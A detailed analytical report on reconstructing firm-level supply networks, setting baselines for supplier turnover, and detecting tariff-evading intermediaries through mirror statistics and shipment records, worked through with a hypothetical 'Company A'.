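A model must be trained on known links, which are scarcest where an outsider most needs predictions. Mungo, Lafond and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing production networks using machine learning*, tested whether a model trained on one set of firms works on another. They used only industry, location and sales, which are often available even where links are not. Their method, gradient boosting, combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

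| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One of three datasets | Other pairs from the same dataset | 0.91–0.95 |
| FactSet's American and Chinese firms | FactSet's Japanese firms | Above 0.75 |
| FactSet | Ecuador's tax data, and the reverse | Much lower, but better than guessing |

The fall between FactSet and Ecuador is the most relevant result for outside mapping. FactSet's disclosed links come mostly from large firms in rich countries, while Ecuador's tax data cover firms of all sizes in a developing economy. A model trained on disclosed links may partly learn which links firms disclose. For Company A, it could be good at suggesting another large listed customer but poor at suggesting a small private supplier.

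Training a model on one country's tax records and using it to predict another country's links might work better, since Bacilieri and colleagues found that complete national networks closely resemble each other. AIML4OS's *Deliverable 11.1* describes a European project that aims to train models on a real national network, so that the statistical office in each EU country can estimate that country's network. Outsiders would benefit only if the offices released the models or their results.

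Evidence about a specific pair of firms can be a much stronger sign of a link than their industries and sizes. One study in the review used phone records from an unnamed European country. If two firms averaged more than 30 seconds a day on the phone with each other, the chance that they were trading partners was about 90%. Outsiders can't get phone records, and the public substitutes are weaker. Another study tried to infer links from sales that rose and fell together, but its F1 score was only 0.2 to 0.3. Trading partners' sales do move together more than other firms' sales on average, but so many unconnected firms' sales also move together that the pattern can't reliably identify partners.

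### Estimating a whole network

Sometimes an analyst has no known links to train a model on but knows each firm's sales, its spending and roughly how many links the economy has. Many networks would fit those totals. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the analyst spreads probability over these networks as evenly as the known facts allow, to assume as little as possible beyond those facts. For example, an analyst who knew only that exactly one of four pairs of firms trades would give each pair a 25% chance.

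Ialongo, de Valk and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstructing firm-level interactions*, adapted this principle to trade between firms. The derivation has four steps.

The first step is to assign every possible network G a probability P(G), choosing the probabilities that maximize the entropy, −Σ P(G) ln P(G), while giving each firm the right number of customers and suppliers on average.

Second, solve that problem. Under the solution, each pair of firms is independent of the others. A pair without a link has a weight of 1, and a pair with a link has a weight of x·y, where x depends on the seller and y on the buyer. The probability of a link is its share of the total weight:

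p = x·y / (1 + x·y)

Third, replace x and y with something observable, since outsiders rarely know how many partners a firm has. Earlier models assumed that x rises in proportion to the seller's sales and y in proportion to the buyer's total spending. This is an assumption about firms, and it doesn't follow from the entropy principle. It also ignores what firms make. As Devetak and Mandel (2026), in *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction*, point out, it would give a large forestry company a high chance of supplying a large carmaker. Ialongo and colleagues therefore replaced total spending with the buyer's spending on the seller's sector:

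p = z·s·w / (1 + z·s·w)

Here s is the seller's sales, w is the buyer's spending on the seller's sector, and z sets how dense the network is.

Fourth, adjust z until the probabilities of all the pairs add up to the known or assumed number of links.

Suppose Company A spends $2 million a year on pressure seals, so w = 2. With z = 0.05, a seal maker with sales of $10 million has z·s·w = 0.05 × 10 × 2 = 1, so the probability of a link is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The table adds two smaller seal makers and shows how the probabilities change if the analyst assumes a denser network.

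| Seal maker's sales | Probability at z = 0.05 | Probability at z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 67% |
| $4 million | 29% | 44% |
| $1 million | 9% | 17% |

The probabilities depend heavily on z, and therefore on how many links the analyst thinks exist. Whatever the value of z, the formula ranks the sellers for any one buyer and product by their sales, and gives sellers with equal sales the same probability. If Company A bought no seals, w and every probability in the table would be zero.

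The model then estimates the value of each link. If all seal makers together sell $40 million, the largest one here has a quarter of the market, so the model's estimate of its average sales to Company A is a quarter of Company A's $2 million, or $500,000. That average includes the 50% chance that the link doesn't exist, so the link's expected value if it does exist is $1 million.

### How well the estimates match real networks

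Ialongo and colleagues tested the formula on 2019 payments between business customers of two Dutch banks, ABN AMRO and ING. Each bank's network had roughly 100,000 firms and a million links. Adding sectors improved the fit, and narrower sectors improved it further. The fit was much worse when the researchers shuffled the sector labels at random, so the gain came from information about products and not just from the model's extra parameters. The model reproduced the overall distribution of partners fairly closely. But firms of similar size varied much more in how many partners they had than the model predicted, and the researchers did not expect it to recover a firm's exact partners.

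Outsiders rarely know how much a company spends on each sector, but they can estimate it from an input-output table, which shows how much each industry in a country buys from every other. If sensor makers on average spend 4% of their supply budget on metal castings, an analyst would assume that Company A spends $12 million of its $300 million supply budget on them. Fessina, Cimini and colleagues tested this shortcut on Ecuador's tax data in *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (2024), trying to find the firms whose failure would most damage the economy. A model using each firm's actual spending by sector and a model using industry averages each identified seven of the ten riskiest firms.

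That result covers only large dealings. Before the test, the researchers removed every link worth less than $22,300, which left 6% of the links and about half of the firms. They also gave both models the true number of links for each selling sector, which an outsider wouldn't have.

Devetak and Mandel had less success with about 200,000 Hungarian firms. Their model matched the trade between industries almost perfectly, but it did not reproduce how the number of partners really varies from firm to firm, or the damage that each firm's failure would cause. The extra information in the Ecuadorian test may explain some of the difference. Matching the industry totals is weak evidence that the estimated links are right.

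The largest reconstruction so far uses even less information. In *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) built an American network of 6.46 million firms and 340 million links using only an input-output table and official counts of firms by industry and size. This took about four hours on one workstation. They chose the average of about 50 suppliers per firm in advance, so the number of links mostly reflects that choice and is not an independent estimate. The firms are also artificial. The official counts give the number of firms in each size class, and the researchers drew each firm's size at random, so no firm in the network represents Company A or any other named company.

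They tested the method by reconstructing Japan's network without using any Japanese links, then comparing its tail exponent with that of the real network. The tail exponent measures how quickly firms with very long customer lists become rare. Japan's is about 1.3, which means that about 2.5 times as many firms have at least 1,000 customers as have at least 2,000. The reconstruction gave 1.2 to 1.5. This is encouraging, but the exponent depends on a model setting that the researchers fix separately for each economy instead of estimating it from the industry data. The reconstruction also gave firms longer customer lists than supplier lists, as in real economies. This result is more impressive because the model treats buyers and sellers alike when it converts size into links.

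*Synthetic supply networks* (Ng, Mungo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that generates artificial firms to match published statistics about real networks. For Hungary, the method produced 100,000 firms with an average of 38 suppliers each and closely reproduced the input-output table. The researchers warn that some other procedures they tried matched the target statistics but produced networks that were obviously unrealistic when plotted.

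### What disappears when small links are left out

Many sources record only large relationships, such as those with customers that bring in 10% of a company's revenue. Bhattathiripad and Veetil used their reconstructed networks to estimate how much of the network this misses. In all six economies they studied, links worth less than 1% of a buyer's spending accounted for 88 to 99% of second-order reach (the customers of a firm's customers). One step further, they accounted for more than 96%.

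Suppose a map left out purchases that made up less than 1% of a buyer's spending on supplies. For Company A, that cutoff is $3 million, so the map would keep the chipmaker that sells it $8 million of chips but omit a trading company that sells it $1 million of parts. It would also omit most paths through Company A's large customers, because a buyer with more than 100 suppliers spends less than 1% on the average one.

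The exact percentages are less certain than the general point, because nobody observed the value of these links. The model assigned the values by spreading each buyer's spending as evenly as its other constraints allowed, and real buyers may concentrate their spending more. But large buyers with hundreds of suppliers must have many small links however they divide their spending. An analyst tracing a chain of firms should therefore keep small links wherever a record shows them.

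### Using the estimates for Company A

Estimates are most useful for deciding where to search. Suppose Company A makes sensors, and none of its known partners makes circuit boards, which sensor makers normally buy. A model could rank the likely board makers, and the analyst could search their filings, websites and shipping records for Company A's name. A ranking could also shorten the list of possible names for "Customer 1" in an annual report. The analyst should add a link to the map only when a record supports it. Even a 90% probability describes pairs of firms with similar features and is not evidence that the two firms in question have dealt with each other.

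An estimated network can also serve as a null model, a picture of what an analyst would expect if nothing unusual were happening. But it has to be realistic in whatever respect the analyst is testing. Most of these models draw each link independently, so they produce too few pairs of firms that buy from and sell to each other. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's estimated American network, only 0.09% of links have a matching link in the opposite direction, compared with 3% in a sample of real American links. Ng and colleagues got 0.7%, compared with 3 to 5% in real national networks.

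With 44 partners, Company A would ordinarily have two-way links with one or two of them. The American reconstruction would predict 0.04, making even one two-way partner look like a 1-in-25 event. An analyst who relied on it would find ordinary mutual trade suspicious. Ng and colleagues suggest rearranging the estimated links until the share of two-way links is right, while keeping each firm's number of partners the same.

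These models are worse at finding unusual partners because they reproduce typical behavior. Suppose one of Company A's five young trading companies has sales of $400,000 and is in a sector where Company A spends $1 million. With z = 0.05, the formula gives it a 2% chance of being a supplier. An established distributor in the same sector with sales of $10 million gets 33%. If the young company were the real supplier and the records missed it, the model would probably choose the distributor instead, making Company A's suppliers look more typical than they are.

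A low probability doesn't make a recorded link suspicious. In the economy of 10,000 firms, the average pair has a 0.1% chance of trading, so many ordinary links look unlikely in advance. The usual tests of these models also don't measure how well they find concealed partners. Brintrup and colleagues, for example, hid a random share of the known links and checked whether the model could recover them, whereas a dishonest manager would choose which links to hide. Estimated links therefore belong in a separate file, and any search for strange partners should use only the recorded ones.

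## How fast ordinary business relationships begin and end

After name matching, Company A has lost 12 of its 40 known partners in a year and gained 16. Whether a 30% loss is unusual depends on how many partners similar firms lose in an ordinary year. Published rates of link turnover range from about 7% to 55% a year, so almost any count of exits will look high against one rate and ordinary against another. An analyst should therefore choose a baseline before counting exits.

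### Two exit rates from the same tax records

Reisch and colleagues used Hungarian tax records from 2014 to 2022, which contain 711,248 firms and 38,644,400 links. They excluded 2014 because its data were poor, and calculated their main rates for 2015 to 2017, when the reporting rules stayed the same. In an average year, 55% of links disappeared and new links equal to 61% of the previous year's total appeared, so the number of links grew by about 6%. About 25% of firms left the records each year, and new firms equal to 28% of the total joined.

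A firm can disappear from the records without closing down. Reisch and colleagues cite European statistics that put the usual rate of firm exit at 8 to 13% a year. In 2015–2017, a Hungarian firm had to name a supplier only if the VAT on its purchases in a reporting period exceeded 1 million forint, which at the standard 27% rate means roughly €10,000 of goods. A customer that cut its monthly orders from €12,000 to €8,000 could therefore seem to have dropped its supplier.

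Many of the vanished links were also one-off purchases. To exclude these, the researchers built a stable core of pairs that traded at least three times within six months. This removed 77.9% of the links but only 18.5% of the money spent. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* applied a looser filter to Hungarian data, keeping pairs that traded in two different quarters. This reduced the number of links from about 2 million to 1.1 million, but their total value fell by only about 10%.

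In the stable core, 97.9% of links survived from one month to the next. Over a year that compounds to 0.979^12, or 77.5%.

| Reported figure | Network it describes |
|---|---|
| 55% of links gone a year later | All reported links, 2015–2017 |
| 25% of firms gone each year | All reporting firms, 2015–2017 |
| Half of links gone after 13 months | All reported links, 2015–2017 |
| 77.5% of links survive a year | Stable core, followed from January 2017 |

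The 13-month half-life is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If 55% of links are gone after 12 months, the half-life must be under 12 months, and it would be about 10 months if links were lost at a constant rate. On the same assumption, the half-life of the stable core would be about 33 months. The 55% compares calendar years, which may explain some of the mismatch, but the yearly rates are safer to use than the half-life.

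### Which relationships last

Larger links last longer. In the stable core, the difference is greatest among the smallest fifth of links, and above that level survival rises slowly:

| Size of link | Survives a month | Implied survival over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 61.4% | 0.3% |
| 20th percentile | 96.5% | 65% |
| Median, about €480,000 | 96.8% | 68% |
| Largest | 98.8% | 87% |

These rates come from a separate calculation and don't average to 77.5%, so they are more useful for comparing links than for setting a baseline.

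How quickly relationships end also depends on the size of the firm. In the 2025 preprint by Reisch and colleagues, among all reported links, the smallest suppliers lost about 80% of their customers each year and the smallest customers lost about 90% of their suppliers. For the largest firms, both rates were about 30%. With revenue of $400 million, Company A would be a large firm by Hungarian standards, so 30% is a fairer comparison for it than 55%.

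Manufacturers generally had lower turnover than service firms. Finer comparisons between industries are less reliable. The preprint's main text lists agriculture among the more stable supplying industries, but a table in its supplement lists it among the least stable. The table also gives identical figures for 2017 and 2019.

Japanese data give a much lower rate, mainly because they cover a different kind of link. *The Structure and Evolution of Buyer-Supplier Networks* (Mizuno, Souma and Watanabe, 2014) uses partner lists from Teikoku Databank, a business information company. These lists name up to 60 partners in order of importance. The typical list has six or seven customers, although the median firm reported having 50. Between 2008 and 2009, 7.4% of the customer links and 6.7% of the supplier links disappeared.

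After four years, 78.2% of the Japanese customer links remained, more than the 73.5% that would remain if 7.4% were lost every year. Older relationships may therefore be less likely to end, but in Hungary a constant rate of loss fitted the stable core better than one that fell over time. The Japanese comparison also seems to leave out firms that dropped out of the data, which would make links look more durable.

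The Japanese rate is probably a better guide to a listed company's major customers than the Hungarian 55%, because it also covers a firm's most important partners. Annual reports are a poor source for such a rate, because customers disappear from them after falling below the 10% threshold, even if they are still buying.

### Foreign suppliers, and the gaps between orders

*It's Not You, It's Me* (Monarch, 2016) used confidential customs data to follow American importers of Chinese goods from 2003 to 2008. The study treats each combination of a firm and a product as a separate importer. Among importers that bought from China in two consecutive years, 45.9% kept the same main supplier. The average product had 30 Chinese exporters to choose from, so if importers had picked one at random each year, about 3% would have kept the same supplier. About a third of the importers that switched chose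 another supplier in the same city.

A change of main supplier doesn't always end the old relationship or start a new one. In 21.5% of switches, the new main supplier had already been a minor one. But many importers did start and end relationships. In 2006, 53% both added and dropped a supplier, even if inconsistent supplier codes account for some of the recorded changes.

Price is one ordinary reason to switch suppliers. Importers paying the highest prices were two to three percentage points more likely to switch than those paying average prices. In the later journal version, *It's Not You, It's Me*, Monarch (2022) also found that importers switched less often when their supplier offered higher quality.

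Shipping records add another difficulty because, as Flaaen and colleagues found, most pairs of shippers and consignees trade in three or fewer months of the year. Among pairs that had also traded in 2018, only 5% traded in every month of 2019, though pairs that traded monthly accounted for more than half of all trade.

Suppose two firms have a one-in-six chance of trading in any given month, or about two active months a year. The chance of seeing no shipment for six months is (5/6)^6, or 33%. For a full year it is 11%, so an analyst who compares two years would wrongly count about one in nine such relationships as ended. The chance falls below 5% only after 17 months without a shipment. When trade resumed, the analyst could also mistake the old partner for a new one.

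The end of a relationship is easier to detect when the partner ships on a regular schedule. Company A's foundry ships every six weeks, so a six-month gap in the records would mean about four missed shipments. That is much better evidence of a break than the same gap for a partner with no regular schedule. The analyst should therefore judge each gap against that partner's usual interval.

### Testing Company A's exits

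A binomial test gives the probability that a firm with 40 partners would lose at least as many as Company A did if nothing unusual were happening. It assumes that every link has the same probability p of ending within the year and that links end independently of one another. The probability of exactly k exits is then:

P(k) = C(40, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(40 − k)

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k links out of 40. Adding up P(k) for k from 14 to 40 gives the probability of 14 or more exits.

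| Baseline | Yearly exit rate | Expected exits | Chance of 14 or more | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, main customers | 7.4% | 3 | About 1 in 2 million | About 1 in 50,000 |
| Hungary, stable core, 2017 | 22.5% | 9 | 4.9% | 17% |
| Hungary, all links, largest firms | 30% | 12 | 30% | 56% |
| Hungary, all links | 55% | 22 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

If relationships ended at the stable core's rate, the chance of at least 14 exits, the count before name matching, would be just under 5%, the cutoff researchers often use for statistical significance. Name matching reduces the count to 12, and the chance of at least that many is well above the cutoff. The looser matching rule reduces the count to 11, and the chance of at least that many is 28%.

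The choice of baseline matters even more. If 55% were the right rate, both counts would be surprisingly low. The chance of 14 or fewer exits would be about 0.9%, and the analyst would have to explain why Company A had kept so many partners. If the Japanese rate were right, even 12 exits would be an extraordinarily high number.

None of these rates quite fits Company A. Its 40 names come from public records, so they include some large, lasting relationships and perhaps some firms that shipped to it once. Partners can also disappear from public records while they are still trading with it. If 22.5% of the links really ended and the second year's search missed 10% of the rest, the expected share of apparent exits would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.10, or about 30%. This equals about 12 of Company A's 40 partners, the same number it appeared to lose.

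The assumption that links end independently is also doubtful, because a closed factory or a canceled product can end several at once. Mizuno and colleagues found that percentage changes in the number of customers varied nearly as much for firms with many customers as for firms with fewer. If customers left independently, those changes would have varied less for firms with many customers.

Suppose the exit rate is 20% in nine years out of ten and 45% in the tenth. The long-run average is still 22.5%, but the chance of 14 or more exits in a randomly chosen year rises from 4.9% to 11%. The binomial test therefore understates the chance of large losses.

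Company A's 16 entries are an ordinary number compared with the growth of Hungary's stable core, which gained about 870 links a month in 2017 on a base of roughly 28,000. At that rate, a firm with 40 partners would gain almost 15 in a year, though some of the new links would end within the year.

The new partners themselves may be less ordinary. Reisch and colleagues found that, within an industry, new links tend to go to suppliers that already have many partners. A supplier with 20 links was a little over twice as likely to gain another as one with 10. Five trading companies under two years old do not fit that pattern especially well, though wholesalers as a group supply nearly every industry.

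### Building a baseline from similar firms

The best comparison for Company A is other sensor makers of similar size, observed over the same two years. The analyst should search the same sources for each of them on the same dates and apply the same name-matching rules. Missed records and false splits then affect the peers about as much as they affect Company A.

Suppose the analyst finds 30 such firms, and seven of them lost at least 30% of their known partners. Counting Company A, eight of 31 firms, or 26%, lost at least that share, so its losses are unremarkable. This ranking doesn't assume that links end independently, because a shock that hits several partners of one firm at once can also hit the partners of its peers. But 30 peers can support only a modest claim, because even if Company A had lost a larger share than any of them, the figure would be one in 31, or 3.2%.

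Splitting the comparison by type of link helps because customers may leave at a different rate from suppliers. A firm with many small suppliers should also lose more of them than a firm with a few large ones. If Company A imports mostly by sea and its peers import by air, their shipping records are not comparable. The analyst should choose the peers and categories before looking at Company A's result, to avoid picking the ones that make it look unusual.

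Company A's own history is a useful second check. If it lost 11, 13 and 10 partners in the three previous years, a loss of 12 is normal for it, even if its peers lose fewer. But the rate could be steady because a problem began years ago, so this check can't replace the comparison with its peers.

### Shocks that change the baseline

Changes in reporting rules affect turnover rates as well as the number of recorded links. Even in Hungary's stable core, the share of links ending each month rose from about 2% to 3.4% after the country abolished its reporting threshold in June 2020. At the higher rate, only 66% of links would survive a year, and a firm with 40 partners would have a 50% chance of losing 14 or more that year. The pandemic may have contributed, but Reisch and colleagues attribute such changes mainly to the threshold.

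They also applied the original threshold to all the later data, but the breaks in mid-2018 and mid-2020 remained, probably because the new rules had changed how firms reported their transactions. An analyst therefore can't always repair such a break by filtering the data, and should take the baseline from a period with a single set of rules.

The pandemic changed which firms traded with each other. Flaaen and colleagues studied American furniture imports, comparing each quarter's change with the average for the same quarter in the three previous years. The fall in early 2020 came largely from importers that stopped importing. By early 2021, furniture imports were more than 60% above their late-2019 level, and roughly half of that growth came from trading relationships that had not existed then. A furniture company with many new suppliers in 2021 was therefore typical of much of its industry.

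Tariffs can take years to have their full effect. According to NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains*, China's share of American imports fell between 2017 and 2020 mainly in skill-intensive products and in products that other producers could start making relatively quickly. Between 2021 and 2025, the decline spread to goods that need specialized parts and to products whose buyers tend to stay with their suppliers. Companies seem to have waited to see whether the tariffs would last before leaving suppliers that were hard to replace. A baseline rate of supplier turnover from 2019 could therefore be too low for a sensor maker that left its Chinese suppliers in 2024.

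Mergers create exits and entries without any decision by the firm under study. If two of Company A's suppliers merge under a new name, the records show two exits and one entry, although Company A may be buying the same parts from the same factories. In their preprint, Reisch and colleagues put the rates of mergers and splits in Hungary at around 4% between 2015 and 2021, so mergers are unlikely to explain most turnover there. They could still matter a great deal in a consolidating industry.

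### Whether AI purchasing tools change normal turnover

These turnover rates predate the AI purchasing agents of 2026, so they can't show whether such agents have made firms change partners more often. The Hungarian records end in 2022, the shipping study in 2021, the Japanese lists in 2012 and Monarch's customs data in 2008.

Monarch's model estimates the costs of switching suppliers, which could include the difficulty of finding alternatives and the risk of dealing with a stranger. In the model, halving these costs for 50 of the most valuable products that the United States bought from China would cut the share of importers that keep their supplier from 51% to 13%. If AI agents made it much easier to find and vet suppliers, turnover could therefore rise sharply even if no firm's goals changed. But this is a simulation based on trade in the 2000s, and it doesn't measure how much AI lowers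 those costs. Purchasing software could instead reduce turnover, for example by reordering automatically from an approved list.

If Company A buys through AI agents, its peer group should include other firms that do so, and the analyst should compare their supplier turnover before and after they adopted the software. But if the group contains only such firms and they all use the same purchasing software, Company A will look normal when the same fault develops in all of them.

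## Testing for new intermediaries in trade

Company A's totals of 12 exits and 16 entries are ordinary, but an exit and an entry can be connected. Five of the new partners are young trading companies, and one of them could now be an intermediary between Company A and a firm it used to deal with directly.

### What an inserted intermediary looks like

When an intermediary comes between a seller and a buyer, their direct link disappears and two new links appear, from the seller to the intermediary and from the intermediary to the buyer. The new links start at about the time the old one ends and carry similar goods in similar amounts.

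Suppose Company A's foundry in India stops shipping to it in June, and one of the new trading companies, Halvane in Vietnam, starts in July:

| Link | January–June | July–December | Where an outsider might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry to Company A | 33,600 kg | 0 | American import records |
| Foundry to Halvane | 0 | 34,100 kg | Indian export or Vietnamese import records |
| Halvane to Company A | 0 | 33,200 kg | Vietnamese export or American import records |

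The test needs all three changes. Without the link from the foundry to Halvane, Company A may just have changed suppliers, and without the link from Halvane to Company A, the foundry may have replaced one customer with another. The pattern is only a lead when one of the three is missing from the records, which happens often, partly because importers can have names removed from American manifests.

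Some triangles will also appear by chance. Company A's 12 exits and 16 entries make 192 possible pairs of an old partner and a new one. If 1% of those pairs traded with each other for unrelated reasons, the analyst would find about two links. A coincidence is much less likely if the goods, weights and dates also match.

The analyst should also rule out that Halvane is only a freight forwarder, because a forwarder named on the bills of lading could produce the same pattern without reselling anything.

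### The mirror gap between two countries' records

Customs statistics can show whether intermediaries and false paperwork are common on a trade route, which helps in judging a single case. Two countries each record the trade between them, and these paired records are called mirror statistics. The mirror gap is the exports one country recorded minus the imports its partner recorded. Many countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, so the analyst has to add these costs to the exports before subtracting.

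If India records $10 million of castings exported to another country, and freight and insurance add 6%, the other country should record about $10.6 million in imports. If it records $9 million, the gap is $1.6 million, or 15% of the expected value. Without the adjustment, the gap would appear to be only $1 million.

The best-known test of this kind is by Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*. They compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to mainland China in 1998 with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, for 1,663 products. Then they fitted this equation:

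log(exports) − log(imports) = α + β · tax + error

Here tax is China's tariff plus its value-added tax on the product. The constant α absorbs the average effect of freight, so freight would distort the result only if it were systematically higher or lower for heavily taxed goods. The estimate of β was 2.93, so the gap widened by about 3% for each additional percentage point of tax.

Much of the evasion seems to have been relabeling. The gap was wider where importers could pass a product off as a similar one with a lower tax. In 1996, the average gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the most lightly taxed types in the same product groups. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, the difference fell to about 3%.

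The size of a gap is much weaker evidence than its relationship with taxes. For the average product in the study, the gap was negative, meaning China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports. Fisman and Wei attribute this to Chinese customs counting some goods that only passed through Hong Kong, such as Taiwanese exports, as Hong Kong exports. That mistake did not depend on the tax rate, since the same rate applied whichever origin was recorded.

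The same caution applies to the gap between Chinese and American trade records. In 2025, China recorded $112 billion more in exports to the United States than the United States recorded in imports from China. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘If your tariff was 0%, there’s no need to commit fraud’*, presents this gap as a sign of growing tariff evasion. Freight can't explain it, because freight would make the American figure larger. But the gap combines undervalued goods with relabeled ones, and the two countries may also record some shipments differently.

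A test for mirror gaps can also miss an intermediary completely. If a Chinese exporter declares that its goods are going to Vietnam, and the American importer declares that they come from Vietnam, neither country counts them as trade between China and the United States, so the two records agree and there is no gap.

### How much trade passes through hubs

Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008), looked for intermediaries more directly. For each product, they calculated the share of 29 countries' exports to China that went through Hong Kong from 1996 to 2001. The average was about 23%. China charged the same tariff whether goods came directly or through Hong Kong, so importers could not lawfully save on tariffs by using that route.

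Even so, the share going through Hong Kong rose by 0.29 percentage points for each additional point of tariff. At the average tariff of 19%, that comes to 5.5 points, or almost a quarter of the indirect trade. The relationship disappeared for products almost entirely exempt from tariffs, as expected if evasion was the motive. Comparing each product only with itself over time gave lower estimates of 0.11 and 0.17 points. By the same arithmetic, evasion would account for only 9 to 14% of the indirect trade.

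Even on a route where evasion was a real problem, most of the trade through Hong Kong probably had other causes. Middlemen there also matched buyers with sellers, sorted goods by quality and saved on transport.

Stops along the way are even more common. *Entrepôt* (Ganapati, Wong and Ziv, 2022) traced containers bound for the United States between April and October 2014 by combining bills of lading with ships' movements. Only 20% came directly from their country of origin. The median shipment stopped in two other countries, and most changed ships in a third country. These figures count ships' stops, not resales, and a container that changes ships in Singapore normally keeps the same owner. An analyst should therefore add an intermediary to the map only when a record names a company, not because the goods passed through a port.

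### Rerouting through Vietnam, measured three ways

Records of individual shipments allow a much closer test. *Exports in Disguise*, by Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, studies Vietnam after the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. It uses Panjiva's records, which cover nearly all of Vietnam's trade by sea, air and land from 2018 to 2021 and include values and company tax numbers.

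They counted trade as rerouted if the same narrowly defined product came in from China and went out to the United States within the same quarter. The rerouted amount is whichever of the two flows is smaller. The result depends on whether the goods must pass through the same country, province or firm, as an invented example with two provinces illustrates:

| | Imports from China | Exports to the United States | Counted as rerouted |
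|---|---|---|---|
| Province 1 | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| Province 2 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| Whole country | $4 million | $5 million | $4 million |

The country-level test assumes that one province's imports could have become another's exports, which is sometimes wrong. In 2021, clothing makers in two Vietnamese provinces were the main users of a type of wool yarn from China, while a Swiss-owned factory in a third province made most of the yarn that Vietnam sold to the United States. The country-level test counts this as rerouting, but the province-level test doesn't.

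| Goods must pass through the same | Rerouted share of exports to the US, 2018 | 2021 | Share of export growth explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 15.1% | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| Province | 5.8% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Firm | 1.4% | 1.8% | About 2% |

The last figure in the firm row is calculated from the rounded shares. The result differs by a factor of ten between the strictest and loosest tests. An earlier version of the research, summarized by VoxChina, had a similar spread, from 1.7% at the firm level to 16.5% at the product level.

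Iyoha and colleagues prefer the province-level figure because the firm-level test misses groups of companies that pass goods among themselves. In 2021, American customs officials found that an importer had evaded tariffs on Chinese cabinets through several firms in one Vietnamese province. But the province-level figure can still include lawful trade, because the test doesn't show whether the goods that left were the ones that arrived.

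Broad product categories inflate the results too. A factory that imports refrigerator parts from China and exports refrigerated display cases looks like a rerouter if both products share a four-digit code. Using four-digit codes instead of eight-digit ones made the province-level estimates 2 to 3.7 times as high.

The average tariff increase raised the province-level rerouting share for Chinese goods by 1.74 percentage points relative to goods from other source countries. Still, value added in Vietnam accounted for 39.8% of the growth in its exports to the United States, far more than rerouting did.

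### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Recent American estimates differ for the same reason. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) collects figures from the Commerce Department, the White House Council of Economic Advisers, the bank Goldman Sachs and two supply-chain data companies, Exiger and Altana:

| Estimate by | Billions of dollars a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 40 | Rerouting inferred from product-level trade in 2023 |
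| Council of Economic Advisers | 34–90 | Products in which China lost US market share while a third country bought more from China and sold more to the US |
| Exiger | 51 | Matched shipments of selected products through 27 countries |
| Commerce, narrow | 67 | The same product entering and leaving one local area of Mexico, India or Vietnam within a quarter |
| Commerce, broad | 109 | The fall in imports from China of products that other countries sold more of |
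| Altana | 303 | Goods that went from one facility to another and then to the United States |

The highest of these figures is more than seven times the lowest, and they count different things, although the White House argues that they converge on a large problem. Commerce's broad figure includes buyers who simply switched to a factory in another country. Altana's figure may include real manufacturing. Commerce's narrow figure is the most useful for firm-level work because it adapts the local test from the Vietnam study, though it covers only three countries.

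Part of the dispute is over what counts as transshipment. Reinsch, in *A Short Primer on Transshipment*, notes that customs rules define "substantial transformation", the amount of work that gives a product a new origin, but "transshipment" has always been elastic. Final assembly of Chinese parts in Mexico can lawfully make a product Mexican (Fortune, 2026). Marc Knapper, a former American ambassador to Vietnam, has complained that people mislabel normal supply-chain activity as transshipment (Ganglani, 2026, *Vietnam's $140 billion U.S. surplus isn't driven by illegal transshipment*). Grant-Chapman (2026), in *Transshipment Crackdowns Won't Fix the U.S.-China Trade Imbalance*, also disputes the White House's diagnosis.

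India's trade in air pumps and compressors shows how a country-level test may overstate rerouting. Basis Point Insight's *Why the White House’s China Transshipment Claims Look Like a Red Herring* reports that India imported $1.63 billion of them from China and exported $1.48 billion worldwide, including $335 million to the United States. A test that took the smaller of India's imports from China and its exports to the United States would count the entire $335 million as rerouted. India's large sales to other countries make that hard to believe, although they don't prove that every pump was Indian-made.

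### Five checks on a new intermediary

For a single company such as Halvane, the analyst can look at its age, its other customers, its capacity to make the goods, its markup, and any addresses or officers it shares with the firms it buys from or sells to.

**Age.** New firms accounted for 92% of the firm-level increase in rerouting through Vietnam, so a recent registration date is a good reason to look further. But that figure doesn't measure what share of new firms rerouted goods, and many new firms open because a manufacturer has moved production. The registration date is more informative alongside the shipping dates. A company that registers three weeks before it takes over an existing trade was probably set up with that trade in mind.

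A distributor normally serves many buyers. If Halvane sells similar goods to 30 unrelated firms, it probably wasn't set up for Company A's trade. If it has one supplier and one customer, someone may have set it up for that trade, though a lawful purchasing office could look the same. The records miss some customers, so the analyst should search Vietnamese exports to all countries, not just American imports.

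A capacity check matters when an intermediary appears to be the manufacturer. A firm with 20 workers that exports $30 million of metal housings a year exports $1.5 million per worker. If similar factories export $100,000 per worker, the firm is probably buying most of the housings from someone else. Iyoha and colleagues found that the firms they flagged exported $10,310 more per worker to the United States than others in the same industries. This supports the reasoning behind the check, but it is only an average and doesn't provide a cutoff for a single firm.

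Imports also help distinguish a factory, which should be buying metal, parts or machinery, from a relabeler, which buys finished housings. Exiger treats goods that leave within 90 days of arriving as likely to have passed through without real manufacturing. That is a reasonable way to screen thousands of shipments, but it could wrongly flag a workshop that finishes a batch of castings in a week.

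**Markup.** Vietnamese records include values, so an analyst can compare what Halvane paid with what it charged. If it buys a shipment for $90,000 and sells it for $93,600, the markup is 4%, or less if the purchase price excludes freight to Vietnam. If Halvane claims to have made the housings, 4% is too little to pay for much work. If the suspicion is that a manager at Company A secretly owns Halvane, the warning sign would be a markup far above what other traders charge. The analyst should decide which possibility to test before looking at the price.

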